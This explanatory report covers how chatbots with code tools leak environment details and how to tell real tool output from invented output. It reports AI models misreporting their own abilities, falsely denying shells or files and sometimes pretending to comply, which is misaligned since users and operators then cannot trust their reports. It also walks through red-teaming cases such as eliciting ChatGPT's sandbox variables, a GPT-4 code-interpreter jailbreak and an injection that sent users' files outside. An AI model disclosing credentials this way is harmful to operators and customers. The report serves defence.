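# Getting a deployed chatbot to reveal its files, environment variables and running services through conversation

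## What a deployed chatbot can know about its own machine

Many of the chatbots that companies offer to the public can run code, read files and query databases, so they can report facts about the computers behind them, such as the contents of a directory, the running programs and the internal servers those programs connect to. A reply that gives a user true facts of this kind is an environment disclosure. Some users get one by accident, while others deliberately seek one through the wording and order of their requests, a practice security researchers call elicitation. A chatbot can disclose only information that has reached it, which depends on how its operator set it up.

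### The parts of a deployed assistant

A deployed assistant consists of a language model and the application, tools and instructions around it. The model takes in text and produces text. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message by the operator, the company running the assistant. Orchestration code is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, reads its output and passes replies to the user. A tool is an operation, such as searching the web or running a Python program, that this software carries out when the model's output calls for it. Tools that run code usually do so in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the operator's other systems. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical sandbox as a virtual Ubuntu Linux computer inside a container, with a terminal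 and a file system.

This report uses several terms from operating systems. A file is a named piece of stored data, and a directory, or folder, holds files and other directories. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers use these variables for settings such as a server's address, and sometimes for passwords, to keep them out of the source code. A process is a running program. A service is a process that keeps running and waits for requests from other programs, as a database does. A container is an isolated environment with its own files, processes and variables, and one physical computer can run several containers.

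In a fictional example, customers of an online shop type questions about their orders into a chat window, and a model rented from an outside provider answers them. The shop's system prompt contains instructions on tone, a summary of the returns policy and a rule against discussing internal systems. The model has one tool, which runs Python code in a container on the shop's own servers. Code in that container can reach two services, the orders database and a package mirror. The mirror is an internal server with copies of public Python packages, so the container can install software without access to the open internet. The shop's developers put the database password in an environment variable. It is the only credential in the container, and it gives access to every customer's orders. The application also searches the shop's help articles for each question and adds the closest matches to the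 model's context.

### One request through the tool loop

Suppose a customer asks how much she has spent this year. The application sends the model the system prompt, a description of the Python tool, a help article or two and her question. The model can't query a database, so it replies with a structured request containing the name of the tool and a few lines of code. The application passes the code to the container, where Python runs it. The code takes the password from the environment variable, logs in to the database, adds up her orders and prints a total. The application appends the total to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes a sentence for the customer.

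Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, that the model "never runs anything on its own". For any tool the operator built, the model receives only the operator's description and the result that comes back. Cheng and colleagues write this process as a short algorithm. At turn t, the model produces a tool call aₜ from the task prompt p and the history so far. The sandbox executes the call and returns an observation oₜ, and the software adds the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to the history. These steps repeat until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of turns.

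So anything true and specific that the model writes about its machine must come from p or from one of the observations. For example, the customer's request used the shop's password, but the password never entered the conversation because the code printed only a total. If the code had also printed its environment variables, the password would be in the history and available to every later reply.

It also matters whose computer runs the code. The operator's application executes commands from Anthropic's shell tool, so a directory listing from that tool describes the operator's machine. Anthropic's servers run anything sent through its code execution tool, so a listing from that one describes a container that belongs to Anthropic. Some assistants have both tools, and *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the server-side version, warns that Claude can then pick the wrong one or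 act as if the two environments shared files. A user who asks about "the machine" may therefore get an accurate answer about a different machine from the one they meant.

### The routes by which facts get out

A deployed chatbot can learn the most about its machine from tool output. In Anthropic's tool, a command's result consists of the text it printed, any error text and a code for success or failure. The sample result in the documentation is a directory listing that shows file sizes, owners and a configuration file. A user can get this kind of output simply by asking. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, the software developer Willison (2025) asked Claude in plain words to describe its shell and Python environments. Claude ran a series of commands and reported the Linux version, the user account, the Python version, the memory and the free disk space. Willison checked each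 detail against the command output displayed in the interface, and they matched. He then asked more questions and found environment variables that pointed to a proxy, a go-between server that let the container reach only a short list of sites. Anthropic had already published that list on a help page.

A chatbot's list of running processes can reveal how its system is built. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 study for the security company Trend Micro, Park got ChatGPT's data analysis sandbox to list its running processes. The list included a small web server and the programs that execute users' Python code. Park then obtained the web server's source code, also through conversation, and worked out from its functions how the sandbox exchanges files, code and results with OpenAI's other servers.

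Error messages are a narrower route, and operators overlook it more easily. When a tool fails, the application can send the error text back to the model, and according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude works that text into its reply. In the harmless example given there, a connection error from a weather service becomes an apology that the service is unavailable. But the model receives whatever the error contains, and raw errors from databases and Python programs often include file paths, server names and version numbers. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, also learned from an error how OpenAI restricts a tool. He had ChatGPT try to download from a web address that it had put together itself, and the download failed with a message that the address had not appeared in the conversation before.

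The detail in an error does not always reach the user. In June 2024 Park uploaded a spreadsheet with a hyperlink in one cell, and ChatGPT showed only a generic failure notice. Park's explanation, which is partly guesswork about software he could not see, is that the Python process raised an error, the web server in the sandbox passed it on, OpenAI's own server could not parse it, and the chat page showed a stock message instead. An operator can remove detail at each layer between the sandbox and the user, but may forget to do so.

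With every request, the model receives text the operator has written for it, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which people tend to forget. In one version of Anthropic's code tool, the description includes a 90-second limit on certain pieces of code, so Claude can state the limit without running anything. Willison came across a ChatGPT download tool and could find no documentation for it. He asked ChatGPT about the tool, telling it not to search the web, and it described the tool's purpose and two inputs. His tests confirmed the description. The most likely source is the tool description in the model's context. If the shop puts a database name in its system prompt, the chatbot could reveal it to a customer in the same way.

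Retrieved documents work in much the same way, except that nobody reviews them as instructions. If an employee files a troubleshooting note among the shop's help articles, and the note names the server that holds the orders, a customer's question about a failed order may pull the note into the context. The model cannot reliably tell that the note was meant only for staff.

Response metadata bypasses the model. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation shows replies annotated with a container identifier and each file's identifier and name. Anthropic's responses also include a container identifier and expiry time, along with a list of identifiers for the files a command produced. Claude never receives that list. An application that forwards the full response to the customer's browser, when it only needs to send the text, exposes details that the model did not have and so could not withhold.

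A model with none of these sources has no real information about its machine to disclose. It may still be able to print a convincing directory listing from what it learned in training about typical Linux containers, but the listing is invented even where it happens to match the machine's actual files.

### What the shop's assistant could reveal

The parts of the shop's system differ a good deal in what they have to give away.

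| Part | What a reply could reveal | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing about this machine, only general knowledge from training | None |
| System prompt and tool description | The staff's rules, the tool's name and limits, any server or database names in the text | Operator's text |
| Orchestration code | Fragments of its error text; container and file identifiers | Error messages, metadata |
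| Help articles | Internal notes among the public articles | Retrieved documents |
| Python container | Linux and Python versions, directory listings, running processes, contents of scripts | Tool output, error messages |
| Environment variables | Addresses of the database and the mirror; the database password | Tool output |
| Orders database | Names of tables and columns; customers' orders | Tool output, error messages |
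| Package mirror | Its internal address; the packages and versions it offers | Tool output, error messages |

A real product has a closely similar mirror and credential. In January 2026, Willison asked ChatGPT to work out how its container could install packages while the network blocked ordinary outbound requests. Environment variables directed the installation programs to an internal mirror, and they included a user name and password for an account called "reader". The account's name suggests that it can only fetch packages, but in a list of variables its password would look much like the shop's, which gives access to customer records. Other variables pointed to mirrors for Rust and Docker, neither of which the container had installed, and Willison wondered whether they were clues to coming features.

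### Code in a container and code in the browser

All of this assumes that the code runs on a server. Some assistants instead run it on the user's own computer, inside the web browser, using WebAssembly, a binary format that lets compiled programs run in a browser at close to their normal speed. Pyodide is a version of Python for that format. At the time of Park's study, ChatGPT's data analysis feature ran code in a server-side container, while Canvas, its editor for documents and code, ran Python in the browser through Pyodide. Claude's first code tool, from October 2024, ran JavaScript in the user's browser, but the one Willison reviewed a year later ran code on a server.

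Code running in the browser can find much less. Emscripten's *File System Overview*, which documents the software layer under Pyodide, explains that code in the browser's sandbox has no direct access to the computer's files. It gets a simulated file system in memory, which is lost when the page reloads. Slides on Pyodide by Réseau LoOPS (2025) add that the code can't start other processes or open raw network connections, so there are no neighbouring processes or services to list. Canvas still gave Park a real home directory and real environment variables, but they described a scratch area in his own browser tab.

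Park found, however, that Canvas code could reach the internet while the server container could not, because Python in the browser can use the browser's function for fetching web pages. The browser is also an unsafe place to keep secrets. If the shop moved its Python tool there and left the password in an environment variable, it would have to send the password to each customer's computer, where the customer could read it without asking the chatbot.

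### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and a loose label

People often describe attempts to get a chatbot to reveal details of its environment as "prompt-injection style". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the output as if a firm boundary separated the two. Models enforce no such boundary, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

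In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the assistant reads, such as a CV with a hidden line telling a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user. When ChatGPT's code feature was new, Tom's Hardware reproduced an attack in which a user pasted in a web page's address and instructions on the page made ChatGPT send the user's uploaded files to an outside server (*ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*). The test file contained a made-up password, and the attack worked often but not every time.

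Jailbreaking targets the safety training that the model's developer built in, whatever application surrounds it. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", treats it as separate from jailbreaking. Under his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is an injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP's widely used catalogue of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of injection. Willison's distinction is more useful here because it separates the operator's rules from the developer's. A customer who gets the shop's assistant to break its rule about internal systems has performed a direct injection, while one who gets it to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken the model.

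A customer who asks which version of Python the assistant runs, and gets an answer, may have done neither. No one has identified an instruction that Willison's question to Claude overrode. Such questions are still called prompt injection partly because OWASP defines the term so broadly that even a user who inadvertently triggers unexpected behaviour has made a direct injection. A better reason is that the operator's rule and the customer's request reach the model as one stream of text, and David C advises judging the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the shop, that means assuming a stranger can run Python in a container that holds the database password.

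## Real listings and invented ones

When Willison asked Claude about its container, he could compare the answer with the command output on his screen. A customer of the online shop sees only the chat window, where a directory listing looks the same whether it came from the container or from the model's general knowledge of Linux. Confabulated output is made-up text that looks like the result of a command.

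### Why a model can imitate a terminal

Language models are trained on many tutorials, forum answers and bug reports that show a command followed by its output. Nearly every Linux system has the same top-level directories, such as bin, etc and home, so a model can list them correctly for a machine that doesn't exist. If a user asks for a listing, the model is likely to produce one even if the application gives it no tool for running commands.

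The conversation can also stand in for a disk. If a user "creates" a file containing one line of text and later asks to read it, the model can copy the line from its context. But there is no separate record of which files exist and what they contain, so the model has to work this out from the conversation at every turn, and it makes mistakes.

### The simulated Linux machine of December 2022

Within days of ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave asked it to behave like a Linux terminal. ChatGPT had no tool for running code at the time, so none of his commands ran anywhere. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) recounts how he seemed to list directories, create a file and read it back, run scripts, start a simple Docker container and connect to the internet. Degrave sent web requests to imagined versions of ChatGPT's own programming interface, and Willison (2022) described the replies as hallucinations.

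A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the story was true, because the exchange seemed close to impossible without a real virtual machine or very selective reporting. Radford Neal replied that ChatGPT did behave this way and posted a long transcript of his own. In it, he stored a small C program in a file, used a text-replacement command to change one letter throughout, then compiled and ran the result. ChatGPT printed the correctly altered message.

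Other parts of the transcript could not have come from a working computer. Neal's home directory had the same listing as the top-level directory. ChatGPT added 5 and 7 correctly, but when Neal asked for the answer in base 5, it printed 32 instead of 22. An early listing of one directory contained 56 names, but a later count gave 179 lines, although Neal had added nothing to it. Each output looks reasonable alone, and a reader notices the last error only by comparing two answers far apart in the transcript.

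The internet connection misled people in a different way. One commenter in the same discussion couldn't get it to work, but the commenter's girlfriend eventually did by looking up a website's numeric address and connecting to it directly. On a real network, this would be sensible troubleshooting, and success would suggest that the name lookup had been at fault. Here it suggested very little, because the model's training text would also have contained plausible fixes followed by successful connections. Another commenter compared ChatGPT to a friend who pretends to be a computer without taking notes.

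### Fake shells as decoys

Security researchers soon began using this behaviour in honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders put on a network to attract attackers and record what they do. Traditional honeypots such as Cowrie imitate Linux from a fixed configuration, while newer ones pass the attacker's commands to a language model and return whatever it writes. Studies of these honeypots give the best available measurements of how well people recognise invented terminal output.

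Sladić, Valeros and colleagues built a decoy called shelLM on GPT-3.5 for *LLM in the Shell* (2023). They told 12 participants that it was a honeypot and asked them to judge whether each output revealed this. Linux security specialists then reviewed the judgements on 226 commands and found 42 outputs that a real shell would not have produced. The participants had caught 41 of these, but they also objected to 17 outputs that the specialists considered normal, including a directory listing that one participant thought too short. The specialists found nothing inconsistent with Linux in the other 184 invented outputs (81%), so expertise in reading terminal output would not have helped anyone identify those as fake.

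People do much worse when they don't know which system they have. Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025), in *VelLMes*, randomly assigned 89 people in a computer security class either a real Ubuntu computer or a later version of shelLM. Of the 43 who got the fake, 30 (70%) called it a honeypot, but so did 30 of the 46 who got the real computer (65%). A verdict of "fake" was therefore almost no evidence that the system was fake. Some participants distrusted the real computer because its files had tempting names or because the task had been too easy. Sladić and colleagues suspect that the warning about honeypots and the classroom setting made people too suspicious. That seems right, though anyone who examines a surprising reply from a chatbot is likely to be suspicious too.

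Testers of model-driven shells also rely on clues that a chat window doesn't provide. In *SBASH* (2025), nine people tried a decoy built on a small Llama model and complained of slow replies and of arrow and Tab keys that did nothing, among other problems. Chatbot users don't expect the Tab key to complete file names. AI agents that play the attacker also interact longer with model-driven decoys than with simple ones. In *Honeyval* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code had a mean interaction length of about 40 with a rule-based web decoy, and between 78 and 116 with five model-driven ones. This is weak evidence of deception, since an agent may keep probing a system it has already identified as a decoy.

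Newer models still have the weakness visible in Neal's transcript. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations on 1,032 sequences of three related Linux commands, checking whether details such as addresses, ports and process numbers agreed across the three outputs. They agreed in 7% to 21% of sequences, depending on the model, compared with 45% for Cowrie. Consistency also varied greatly with the type of information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in 30% of the sequences about which process owned which network connection, but in 1% of those about the hardware addresses of neighbouring machines.

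These results support cross-checking, in which a tester asks for the same fact in two ways and compares the answers, but they probably overstate how well it works. Wang and colleagues fixed all three commands in advance, so the second could query a network interface that did not appear in the model's first answer. They also reported no consistency score for the real computer that supplied their reference outputs, so it is hard to say how often a contradiction would lead a tester to reject a true listing.

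### What each test proves

The easiest test is to repeat the request in a fresh session. Files in a container usually come from a fixed image, so a real listing should come back almost unchanged, while an invented one may differ each time. Unusual details, such as an odd file name or an exact size, are the most useful to compare because any model can reproduce the standard directories. Some real details also change between sessions, including process numbers, timestamps and the container's own name. An invented answer can also be stable. shelLM, for example, is designed to keep its inventions consistent. Its model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero, and the model receives the record of an attacker's earlier sessions whenever that attacker returns. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could repeat an invention for the same reason, so it is better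 to repeat the request from a second account than in a new chat on the same one.

A computation whose result the model can't guess gives much stronger evidence that code ran. A cryptographic hash works better than simple arithmetic, which current models do well without tools. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters, and the only practical way to find that string is to run the function. The tester invents a long random input, asks the chatbot for its hash and calculates it on another computer to compare. The chance of guessing the first eight hexadecimal characters correctly is 1 in 16⁸, or about one in 4.3 billion. The input has to be new, because the hashes of common words are all over the internet and a model may have memorised them.

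A correct hash proves that code ran somewhere, but not that a listing in the same reply came from that run. The model could call its Python tool for the hash and write the listing from memory. To check for this, a tester can have a single program read the directory and hash the listing together with a fresh random string. If the tester gets the same hash from the listing shown in the chat and the same string, then the program processed that exact text. The listing could still be invented, because the model can write a program that contains a made-up listing and prints it. The tester has to see the code to rule that out. A mismatch doesn't prove that the listing was invented, since the model may have changed a space or shortened a long name when it copied the output into its reply.

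A tester can check whether the assistant is really reading files by planting one that contains a fact the model couldn't learn any other way. The tester can put the file in the environment directly, or publish a software package and have the assistant install it, as one engineer did. If the reply includes the fact, a tool must have opened the file. The fact must not already be in the conversation. Applications often give the model an uploaded file's name, and sometimes its text, so a compressed archive whose contents the model hasn't seen is safer than a plain document. A correct reply shows that the assistant can read this file in this environment, but other entries in the same listing may still be invented.

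The best evidence for an ordinary user is the execution record, a panel in which some products show the code and its raw output. The application produces this panel from the tool's result, so the model can't alter it. Terminal text inside the reply is weaker evidence, however official it looks, because the model wrote it. A user who has the record can check that the code really read the directory and that the output matches the reply. The output may still describe the provider's machine rather than the operator's. The shop's chat window has no such panel, so its customers have to rely on the other tests.

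Asking the chatbot whether it really ran the command is a weak test, because the answer is also generated text and assistants sometimes deny abilities they have.

### How much a repeated listing should persuade

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine a test result with what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose a customer of the shop gets a listing and considers it equally likely to be real or invented, so the prior probability that it is real is 0.5. She repeats the request in a fresh session and gets an identical listing. Assume that this happens with probability 0.95 if the listing is real and 0.2 if it is invented. The probability that it is real, given the match, is then:

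P(real | match) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.475 / 0.575 ≈ 0.83

A failed match would have changed her estimate more, since the same calculation with 0.05 and 0.8 gives a probability of about 0.06. If the assistant shows no other sign of being able to run code and her prior is only 0.1, an identical repetition raises the probability to about 0.35, so the listing is still more likely invented than real.

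The numbers in this example are assumptions, and 0.2 is the most doubtful. It is close to the top of the range that Wang and colleagues measured, but they tested agreement between different commands rather than repetition of the same one. If a listing contains only standard directories, an invented version might repeat with probability 0.8, and a match would then raise the customer's confidence that the listing is real from 0.5 to only 0.54.

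More repetitions help less than they appear to, and ten identical answers from one model may be little better evidence than two. If each session were an independent trial, a second match would raise the customer's probability that the listing is real from 0.83 to 0.96. But the same model with the same instructions tends to produce the same inventions, and the first match is a sign that this may be happening. If an invented listing that has repeated once will repeat again with probability 0.8, the second match raises her probability only to 0.85.

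Research on invented software packages gives some idea of how often models share such errors. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 different invented names from 16 models, and 81% of those names were each produced by only one model. The remaining 19% came from at least two, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a name is real. Directory listings have far more standard content than package names, but the finding suggests a useful control. A tester can put the same request to the same model without any tools, so that whatever it lists is invented. If an unusual file name from the shop's assistant also appears in that answer, its repetition in the shop's chat is very weak evidence that the file exists.

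### False reports and dismissed leaks

A security researcher who mistakes an invented listing for a real one may send the operator a bug report about files that don't exist, which somebody then has to investigate. An attacker who makes the same mistake can waste time on an internal server that the model made up. The opposite error can do the operator more harm. If the shop's developers assume that every such report is a hallucination, they may leave a working database password exposed. Readers questioned whether Marco Figueroa's listings from ChatGPT's container were real, even though ChatGPT does run code there.

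*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) describes tests of 51 applications built on language models, 16 of which let an attacker run code on the application's server through prompt injection. That rate, 31%, is far too high for an operator to dismiss a report that a chatbot has run code on a server without reading it. It isn't the probability that any particular report is true, though, because it counts old applications rather than listings.

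The operator can also check directly, without relying on these probabilities. If a customer sends the shop a screenshot of a password, a developer can compare it with the real one. For a listing, the developer can look in the container or search the tool's logs for the command and its output. The operator can prepare for such reports by placing a file with a long random name in the container. A listing that includes that name almost certainly came from the machine. A listing without it may still be real, because it may cover another directory or omit some files.

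## Refusal and access control

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and deny having files or a shell (a program that runs typed commands) when it has both. For example, one of the shop's developers might test the assistant by asking for the container's environment variables, be told that it can't access any, and conclude that the database password is safe. But the refusal doesn't restrict access to the password, which Python code in that container reads whenever a customer asks about orders.

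A refusal is the model's choice not to answer or act, and it doesn't change the assistant's technical permissions. An access control is a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks unauthorized actions. If the shop gave the container a database account that could read only the current customer's orders, the database would reject every other query, whatever the model wrote. Leaving data out of the container has a similar effect, since code can't print a password that isn't there.

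### "I cannot", "I am not allowed to" and "I will not"

Only some of an assistant's refusals describe the system. "I cannot" is a claim that a tool, a file or a permission is missing, which anyone with access to the server can check. If the reply is "I will not", the action may well be possible, because that wording describes only the model's behavior in that reply.

"I am not allowed to" is harder to interpret because it may refer to an access control, to a sentence in the system prompt that no software enforces, or to a rule the model has made up. The shop's assistant could truthfully tell a customer that it isn't allowed to discuss internal systems, because the system prompt contains that rule, but the rule doesn't restrict what the Python tool can read.

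Models don't reliably choose correctly between "I cannot" and "I will not". *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) follows one user's long conversation with a chatbot it calls Model-Z. The chatbot readily criticised other companies but said it had no basis for judging its own provider. The user suspected a rule against negative judgements of the provider. Model-Z agreed that this explanation was coherent but still said it was unable to judge. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one user's interpretation and a chatbot's agreement is a poor guide to its real rules. If the user was right, though, Model-Z said "I cannot" where "I will not" would have been accurate, and nothing in the chat would have revealed the difference.

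### An engineer's exploration of ChatGPT's sandbox

*Poking Around ChatGPT's Sandbox* describes how a software engineer got ChatGPT to show him things it had said it didn't have. He wanted to know what its code environment could do with files, running processes and the network, and he listed his attempts in a ten-row table. He used a version of his own Python package that was released on 28 January 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for hookedllm* (2026), so he can't have finished the work before then.

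ChatGPT told the engineer that it had no shell and no files to inspect. He challenged the claim and asked for evidence instead of an explanation. ChatGPT then returned real output from the environment it had just denied having. Later it started refusing again mid-session, although it had already shown it could do what he asked.

ChatGPT read out single files more readily than it produced bulk dumps, but in one session it returned a broad set of environment variables.

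The engineer checked that the environment was real by having ChatGPT install hookedllm, a package he had written. Its latest version was too new to be in the model's training data, so the installation is good evidence that code ran in a working container. The installation doesn't show that the environment variables were genuine, although Willison had also obtained some from ChatGPT.

All of this comes from one person, who gives no success rates and whose results varied from session to session. His account doesn't establish how often ChatGPT refuses such requests, or whether his challenges changed its answer, since simply repeating the request might have worked as well. However, a single piece of real output is enough to show that a denial was false.

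A user on OpenAI's forum describes similar swings in *Code interpreter sandbox?*. For about a day, the user's custom version of ChatGPT kept saying that it couldn't run code. Another time, it wouldn't look at its file system until the user told it the environment was sandboxed. The claim that it couldn't run code may have been true, because the code tool could have been down that day.

### GPT-4's rules in 2023

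False denials date back to early versions of ChatGPT's code tool. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a LessWrong post, covers about 20 hours spent using one such version in May 2023. GPT-4 repeatedly listed rules that it supposedly had to follow, and the post describes tests of six of them.

| What GPT-4 told the user | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Conversations share no data | A file from one conversation was still there in another, because both used the same virtual machine |
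| It can't run system commands | It ran a directory listing, though it sometimes refused |
| The environment ignores instructions to pause a program | The program paused for the right length of time |
| It can read files only in its own data folder | It could read nearly any file on the machine |
| It can write and delete only in that folder | It wrote and deleted files elsewhere |
| Limits prevent heavy use of the machine | Each Python process had to stop after 120 seconds, but GPT-4 could run several in a row |

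When the writer reported that the pause had worked, GPT-4 responded firmly that there must be some error, and its answer changed only after a demonstration.

One test involved ping, a small program that checks whether another computer answers. OpenAI had removed it from the machine, so the command produced an error however the user asked for it. GPT-4 was willing to use Python libraries that do the same job, which got around the missing program. But the writer never found a way to connect to the internet, because OpenAI had isolated the machine from it, and persuading GPT-4 could not change that.

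The writer saw the broken rules as signs of poor security. A commenter who claimed to have helped build the feature, and whose identity the site doesn't confirm, replied that the security boundaries were "not in the model" or in the Python interpreter. The commenter wrote that the sandbox held nothing private and that users were meant to run code and look around. The commenter added that many of the behaviours the writer had taken for security measures were unwanted, and that OpenAI was trying to make the model more flexible. A README file on the machine also said users should expect to be able to see and modify files. Willison's *OpenAI public bug bounty* reproduces OpenAI's bug bounty rules, which also describe running code inside the sandbox as an intended feature.

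### A weaker observation from Kimi

*I Audited an AI Chatbot's Sandbox Like a Black-Box Linux Machine* describes the six hours Alex72-py spent examining the environment behind Kimi 2.6 Instant, a Chinese chatbot. Alex72-py had noticed that Kimi's statements about its abilities didn't always match what the system allowed, and decided to measure instead of asking.

The account gives "I don't have internet access" as a typical denial. This was true only of the container that ran Kimi's code, where command-line requests, a browser and raw network connections all failed to reach the public internet. Kimi's built-in web tools did reach it, through a separate layer. Another typical denial, that Kimi can't access system information, was wrong. Alex72-py read the processor type, the memory limit and the environment variables, which included a password for remote login. Alex72-py judged that the network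 restrictions left that password with no meaningful use.

This account is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT exploration. It is undated, comes from one person, and includes none of the conversations containing Kimi's denials. Alex72-py also did not plant a file or package to confirm that the output was real.

### Why models misreport their abilities

When someone asks a model what it can do, it can draw on its training text, the instructions in its context and the tools connected to it, and these can conflict. Training text probably includes many statements that language models can't run code or open files, since that was true of most chatbots until 2023. It also predates the newest features. When Willison found that ChatGPT's container had gained shell commands and package installation, he could find no documentation of the change, so there may have been no text about it for a model to learn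 from.

Developers can also tell a model that it has fewer abilities than it really has. In Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, a podcast recorded in July 2023, one host, swyx, said he thought OpenAI had removed ChatGPT's ability to draw, until he insisted and it drew. Willison, a guest and an experienced developer, had been trying to run uploaded programs. When he heard that ChatGPT could edit video, which seemed to need an outside program, he suspected that OpenAI had just told the model to say it couldn't run them. He then conceded that Python libraries might be editing the video, so he couldn't tell from the chat whether an instruction or a technical barrier had stopped him.

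The 2023 commenter said that telling GPT-4 where it could read and write discouraged it from damaging its own machine. Some of the rules that GPT-4 recited may therefore have come from OpenAI, but the post's writer never saw the system prompt and expected that GPT-4 had hallucinated at least a third of the rules.

Products that look alike can have different tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI first offered its Python tool as an option for paying subscribers and later turned it on by default. The right answer to "can you run code?" therefore depended on the date and the subscription. The differences have since grown. By the end of August 2026, ordinary ChatGPT conversations had apparently lost the ability to install packages, while ChatGPT Work, a product OpenAI announced that July,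 could install them and reach the internet. Willison (2026) called Work "extraordinarily confusing". A model that has learned about one of these products may describe that product's tools while running in another.

The same confusion makes models claim abilities they lack. O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 conversations about Python with a chatbot that had no tools, and found 450 in which a user seemed to assume it had an ability it lacked, such as web access or running code. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these, and sometimes it pretended to comply. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a model playing a facility's assistant says it will contact the police but can only write text. The paper's hypothesis is that the model infers its abilities from its role when nobody has specified them. The same inference might lead the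 shop's assistant to deny having a shell, because shop assistants don't normally have one.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products describe their abilities to users somewhere other than in the conversation. An operator has even less reason than a user to ask the model what it can do, because the application's code lists the tools and the container's settings determine what those tools can reach.

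### Whether the refusal protected anything

The engineer's exploration supports a simple argument against relying on refusals:

1. ChatGPT denied having a shell or files, and later returned real output from them.
2. The permissions of the container were the same before and after the denial. Only the conversation had changed.
3. Code in the container could therefore have produced the same output at the time of the denial.
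4. The denial depended on the model's choice, so it did not protect the data from a user who could get the model to choose differently.

The second step is an inference, because the engineer could not see OpenAI's servers. OpenAI might have switched a tool on or moved him to a different container. But ChatGPT also went back to refusing after it had shown real output, and OpenAI is unlikely to have changed his permissions each time. A tool that sometimes failed is a more plausible alternative explanation. The shop can check its own assistant by running the same command in the container, under the same account, without the model. If the password appears, only a refusal keeps a customer from getting it.

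Access controls can fail too. OpenAI enforced a 120-second limit on each of GPT-4's Python processes, but a user could get more time by running several. After ChatGPT's download tool rejected an address the model had composed, Willison tried a second tool. It accepted a short address, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier parts of the conversation. An operator can find gaps like these by testing the rules directly, without guessing what a user might say to the model.

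### The cost of an attack

Refusals still make an attack take more effort, because many people give up after a refusal and others will spend time on attempts that fail. One commenter on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* thought OpenAI was right to assume that users would gain full control of the virtual machine. The commenter also guessed that OpenAI was misinforming the model to discourage heavy use, and argued that such a measure serves its purpose even if it sometimes fails.

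That is a good argument about heavy use, where the harm adds up gradually. If the model turns away 99 of every 100 wasteful requests, the operator avoids most of the cost. A password is different because one disclosure is enough. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses to print its variables with probability r on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The probability of at least one disclosure in n attempts is then:

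P(disclosure) = 1 − rⁿ

If a model refuses each request with probability r = 0.99, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 0.63. With r = 0.999 it falls to about 0.10, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 0.63. Real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse many similar requests for the same reason, which makes repetition less effective, while an attacker who learns from each reply may need fewer attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the engineer's account gives no actual refusal rate. But software can easily send a thousand messages, so even a high refusal rate may not delay a determined attacker for long.

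### Models that refuse more consistently

The other objection is that better-trained models may refuse so consistently that the distinction between refusal and access control stops mattering in practice. This could be true of some requests. If no wording ever got the shop's assistant to print the password, customers would be as safe from that kind of attack as if the password weren't there. Developers do train models to refuse, and a failure by GPT-4 in 2023 is weak evidence of how often a model from late 2026 would fail.

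The shop would still struggle to show that its assistant met this standard. It can test thousands of requests, but attackers will try others, and the results may not hold after the provider updates the model. The assistant also has to use the password for legitimate orders, so the model can't refuse every request that involves it. A bug in the code could also print the password in an error message, even if the model refused every request to disclose it.

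Developers may not want this kind of consistency either. In a general-purpose assistant, refusing to list files is often a defect, and the 2023 commenter described OpenAI's work on the model that way. By January 2026, ChatGPT was giving Willison its environment variables when he asked. So if a shop rents its model from such a provider, the next version could be more capable and more likely to show a customer what is in the container.

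## Indirect requests that succeed where direct ones are refused

The shop's system prompt tells the model not to discuss internal systems. If a customer asks for the name of the database server, the model will probably refuse, because the question is openly about an internal system. Another customer asks why her order history won't load. She doesn't mention a server, so her question doesn't fall under the rule, but the Python tool returns an error that includes the server's name, and the model repeats the error in its explanation.

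### Innocent questions with sensitive answers

A guardrail is a measure meant to stop an assistant from giving certain answers. Some guardrails are sentences in the system prompt, like the shop's rule. Others are separate programs that check each message before it reaches the model. These programs can check only the message, but the reply also depends on what the tools return.

A guardrail that sees only the user's question can't reliably tell whether the answer will leak information, however well it checks, because the answer also depends on the state of the system. For example, a question about order history is harmless while the database works, but the answer reveals the server's name when the database fails with a detailed error. A guardrail that allows the question will leak the name during a failure, and one that blocks it will turn away ordinary customers the rest of the time.

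A rule in the system prompt could in principle work better, because the model has the tool's output in its context when it writes the reply and could apply the rule to that output too. In practice, models often apply such rules only to the request and then return whatever the permitted task produces.

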